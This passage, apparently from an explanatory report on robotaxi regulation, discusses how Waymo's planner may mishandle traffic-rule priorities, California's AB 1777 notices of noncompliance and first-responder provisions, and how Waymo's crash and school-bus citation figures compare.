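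The car may have correctly ranked the officer above other traffic controls, since it initially obeyed. The fault seems to be that it dropped the instruction too soon. In signal temporal logic (STL), the rule would use the "until" operator to keep the car stopped until the officer gives permission to go. A planner that checks only whether it can currently see a stop signal would drop the rule as soon as a truck passed in front of the officer. The reports do not describe Waymo's code, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It is also unclear whether the software gave progress priority once the officer was out of view.

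### Citing a company instead of a driver

Until July 2026, California police had no clear way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because there was no driver to name on the ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and let it go for that reason. Assembly Bill 1777, which the state passed in 2024, now lets police cite the manufacturer and sets rules for emergencies (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*).

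An officer issues a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" that identifies the alleged violation, and the manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. The law attaches no fine to the notice, but the company risks its permit, because the DMV can investigate a pattern of violations and restrict or suspend driverless operation. For a large company, losing access to freeways is a much heavier penalty than a traffic fine. In Texas, by contrast, the Austin school district issued $300 tickets for passing its buses.

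AB 1777 has no express exception for a car that breaks a rule to prevent a crash. Suppose a Waymo crosses a double yellow line to avoid a pedestrian. An officer may issue a notice but doesn't have to, and the company can use the car's log to explain the manoeuvre to the DMV. The company could also cite California's deployment rules, which excuse departures from traffic law that are necessary for safety. It would have a much weaker explanation if the car had crossed the line to get round a delivery truck.

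An officer at the roadside can see that a car broke a rule but not why, so the DMV would need the car's log to tell a justified override from a mistake. If the DMV only counted notices, it would treat both kinds of violation alike, which could give a company a reason to make its cars brake in lane even when crossing the line was safer.

### Making way for first responders

AB 1777 also covers driverless cars that block firefighters, ambulances or police. The manufacturer must provide a telephone line for emergency services, and the car must have equipment that lets nearby responders talk to a remote operator. Officials can send an electronic message marking off an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

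In July 2026 the federal auto safety regulator, NHTSA, warned robotaxi companies to keep their cars from obstructing first responders and gave them until the end of the month to make changes, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

A planner has to rank these demands carefully. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a rule that made the car get out of a priority vehicle's way, and regulators now want cars to do this more reliably. When an ambulance comes up behind a car that has stopped for a school bus, the car will block the ambulance if staying stopped always ranks higher, but may drive past children if making way always does. The planner needs a separate condition for this situation, which could have the car pull aside without passing the bus, or wait for an instruction if there is no room.

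An area closure is easier to encode because the planner can treat the boundary as a hard constraint for cars outside it. Cars already inside need an exception to drive out.

### Rare violations and crash rates

The recalls can reveal faults in particular override rules, but they can't show how often such rules prevent harm. A car that crosses a line, avoids a pedestrian and returns safely to its lane would probably not cause a recall, and the event might not even be reported. None of the recalls clearly involves a deliberate swerve to avoid an imminent collision, so they provide little evidence for or against the narrow override that D'Amato and colleagues propose. They do show that a manufacturer can get the priority order wrong in ordinary driving, without any moral dilemma. Most of the explanations come from the manufacturers, which have the logs and a financial interest in how regulators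 understand the fault.

By September 2026 Waymo put its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports earlier figures of 80% fewer crashes causing injury, 91% fewer causing serious injury and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they measure crashes rather than compliance with traffic law. Most of the violations behind its recalls caused no crash, so a fleet can have a very good injury record and still repeat the same dangerous mistake at school buses.

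The violations were also rare relative to the amount of driving. Waymo received its 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks in autumn 2025, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles if its cars drove two million miles a week. Most of those miles involved no school bus, so encounters with buses are a better basis for comparison. In January 2026 Waymo said its cars met thousands of school buses safely each week. If that meant at least 2,000 a week, and the number was similar in autumn, there was fewer than one citation per 1,000 encounters. The true violation rate was probably higher, because police and cameras don't record every car that passes a bus. Violations would also have been concentrated in the cities and at the stops where the faulty rule applied, so a low average was little comfort to parents in Austin.
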